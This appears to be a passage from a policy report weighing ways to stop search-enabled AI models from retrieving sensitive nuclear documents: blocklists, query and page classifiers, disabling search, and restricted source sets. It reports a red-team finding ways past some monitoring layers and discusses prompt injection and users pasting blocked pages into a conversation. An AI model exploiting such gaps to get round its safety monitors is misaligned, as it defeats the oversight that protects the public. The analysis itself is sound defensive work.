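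A blocklist covers addresses, so it misses copies and translations of a blocked document at addresses that aren't listed. OpenAI has had trouble with a much easier problem, keeping models away from published answers to its own tests. That problem is easier because OpenAI knows which answers to look for, which a company trying to block sensitive nuclear documents usually would not. OpenAI had to lower an earlier o3 score on the laboratory-protocol test for ChatGPT agent after further work to remove contamination, which suggests that its previous efforts had missed some.

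Blocking whole sites cuts off more legitimate material than blocking individual pages. The Energy Department's research repository contains a great deal of ordinary physics, which is why Roland and colleagues took their nuclear text from it. If a developer blocked the entire repository, students would lose access to reactor physics and historians to declassified reports. Blocking individual reports would avoid this but miss more copies.

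### Screening queries

A developer can also have a classifier check each query the model writes before it reaches the search engine. The classifier can cancel the search or flag it for review.

ChatGPT agent has a version of this for biology. A fast classifier first flags text about biology. A slower reasoning model then decides whether the flagged text falls into a dangerous category and whether the user may see it. OpenAI runs this system on all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to external tools and final answers.

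The fast classifier caught 96% of biology-related content in a sample representative of real traffic. The reasoning model caught 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test. If their misses were independent, the two together would catch about 80%, and probably more on ordinary content. About a third of what the reasoning model flagged was acceptable. OpenAI deliberately accepted that it would sometimes block safe uses. It has not described an equivalent for nuclear subjects.

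FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the system for 40 hours. It thought the system relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasons and uses tools, and that this monitoring could be a single point of failure. It found three ways past some of the layers but none past all of them, and judged the agent more resistant than comparable models.

A query may be only a few words long, so it gives a classifier less to judge than a page does. An arms-control researcher checking a country's claims about enrichment may search for the same words as someone with a covert programme. The user's other messages would help distinguish them, but a classifier that reads only queries does not see those messages. A harmless query can also return a sensitive page. For example, a search for the history of the Gulf War might have turned up the Iraqi documents.

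### Classifiers on fetched pages

A classifier can instead check each page after the software fetches it and before the text enters the model's prompt, then discard the page or remove a passage. This avoids the main problem with a blocklist, which misses copies at unlisted addresses. A classifier trained mostly on English may miss translations. Old reports often exist only as scanned images, so the developer also needs accurate text-recognition software.

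Developers already screen web pages to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page to hijack the model. OpenAI uses several automated monitors for this in ChatGPT agent. It is less clear whether any developer screens pages for weapons information. OpenAI's biology system covers "external tool calls", which could mean the request to a tool, the text it returns, or both. Anthropic's account of its nuclear classifier is unclear on the same point.

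Screening out dangerous pages before they reach the model could also close a small gap in output monitoring, because users watching the model work would not see text from those pages. OpenAI acknowledges that users watching ChatGPT agent may briefly see dangerous biological information even when a monitor blocks the final answer. It considers the risk limited because the text is unlikely to be detailed enough to use.

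The disadvantage is the amount of text. Suppose that a research task involves 50 pages and the classifier wrongly discards 1% of harmless ones:

chance of losing at least one harmless page = 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40%

Losing one page in 50 is a smaller nuisance than a blocked conversation, but the user may not notice the loss. A historian could receive a report on the arms race that omits a declassified document, with no sign that it is missing. The developer could add a note that the software withheld a page, but an attacker could then infer that the page was worth finding. Classifying pages may also take significant computing power. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring, introduced around the time of Astra, adds about 20% computing overhead. That monitoring does a different job from a page classifier, so the figure is only a rough guide.

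### Switching search off for a subject

A developer could use a classifier to detect when a conversation turns to nuclear weapons and then switch search off. The model would answer from what it learned in training or decline. OpenAI does not list this among its safeguards for deep research or ChatGPT agent.

Turning search off blocks copies, translations and scans equally well, because the software fetches nothing. It would probably also reverse the weakening of refusals that Yu and colleagues measured in models with a search tool. Filtering the training data would then matter much more, because search could no longer supply what the filter removed.

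Losing search would mainly hurt people with ordinary questions. A student who asks about a treaty signed last month would get an answer from old training data, or a wrong one. Search makes answers much more accurate. OpenAI found that deep research, which searches the web, answered 86% of questions about people correctly, compared with 55% for o1. If a nuclear classifier were as precise as the fast classifier in ChatGPT agent, about a quarter of the conversations that lost search would be about something else.

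The developer could narrow the subject to weapon design and leave policy and history alone. It would then need a classifier that can tell them apart, which Anthropic tried to build with the NNSA.

### Restricted document sets

A restricted set, the opposite of a blocklist, lets the model read only an approved collection. ChatGPT agent had a limited version of this at launch. To prevent prompt injection, OpenAI allowed the agent's command-line tool to download only images and certain datasets, such as commonly used government ones. The agent's browser could still visit other sites.

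Yu and colleagues' Wikipedia tool also used a restricted set of sources, and refusals fell almost as far with it as with open search. A developer that limits a model to approved sources therefore still needs to test the model's refusals. But the limit gives the developer much more control over what information comes in. Nobody has to find every copy of a dangerous document, because the model can't retrieve a copy unless someone approves it.

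If a model can search only sources its developer has approved, its users depend on what the developer includes. Encyclopedias, textbooks and official statistics would satisfy most students. Historians need archives, which contain the material a cautious developer would omit, and arms-control researchers need recent reports from many countries and languages. A developer could give vetted users a larger collection, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed. OpenAI planned a similar arrangement for biology, in which approved biodefence and life-science customers would get a version of ChatGPT agent that answers dual-use questions in detail but still blocks help with weapons, but it did not announce one for nuclear engineers.

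These controls do not, by themselves, affect text that a user supplies. With ChatGPT agent, that text can include whole folders, because the agent can open files in a user's Google Drive. The developer can also apply a page classifier to these files, but that means inspecting people's private documents.

| Control | Copy on another site | Translated copy | Document the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
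| Blocked sites | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Query screening | Depends on the query | Depends on the query | Misses it |
| Page classifier | Catches it, if the text is readable | Catches it, if trained on the language | Misses it, unless the developer also screens files |
| Search switched off | Blocks it | Blocks it | Misses it |
| Restricted set | Blocks it | Blocks it | Misses it |

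### The argument over retrieval controls

The case for these controls is that they work when public text reaches the model, and a developer can change them quickly. OpenAI says it can rapidly update its monitors for prompt injection when it learns of new attacks. Similarly, if a government posted sensitive papers by mistake, as the United States did in 2006, a developer could block them the day it found out, long before it could train a new model.

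However, someone would have to give the company a list of papers to block, and that list would be sensitive for the same reason as the Livermore physicists' reading list. A government agency could instead supply risk indicators for a classifier that screens web pages, as the NNSA did for conversations. The indicators would reveal less than a list, but the classifier would also miss more of the papers.

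The argument against retrieval controls is that a user whose request is refused can find the same page with an ordinary search engine, paste it into the conversation and ask the model to explain it. The controls affect only whether the model finds the page, and a user can find a famous document in a minute. O'Brien and colleagues made much the same point when they argued that a model can add little to what search already provides.

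The objection is weaker for obscure documents, which a person might not find with an ordinary search. The best evidence is SecureBio's ten questions, where ChatGPT agent found answers that o3 usually missed and that were sometimes in a single publication. But a blocklist is least likely to contain an obscure document, because someone has to know about it to list it. Page classifiers and restricted sets don't have this weakness, so they are better suited to the documents where retrieval controls matter most.

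Hosted search also gives the developer a record of which documents the model looked for and read. OpenAI expects that anyone using its agent to make a biological weapon would have to question it for weeks or months, and it scans conversations for signs of this, bans accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. A nuclear project would presumably take at least as long, so the search record could reveal a pattern that no single conversation would. OpenAI has tested a system for Astra that combines warning signs from several conversations, but it describes this for self-harm and violence, not weapons research. The record is useful even when every page in it is public, but it also covers journalists and historians who spend months reading about nuclear weapons for legitimate reasons.
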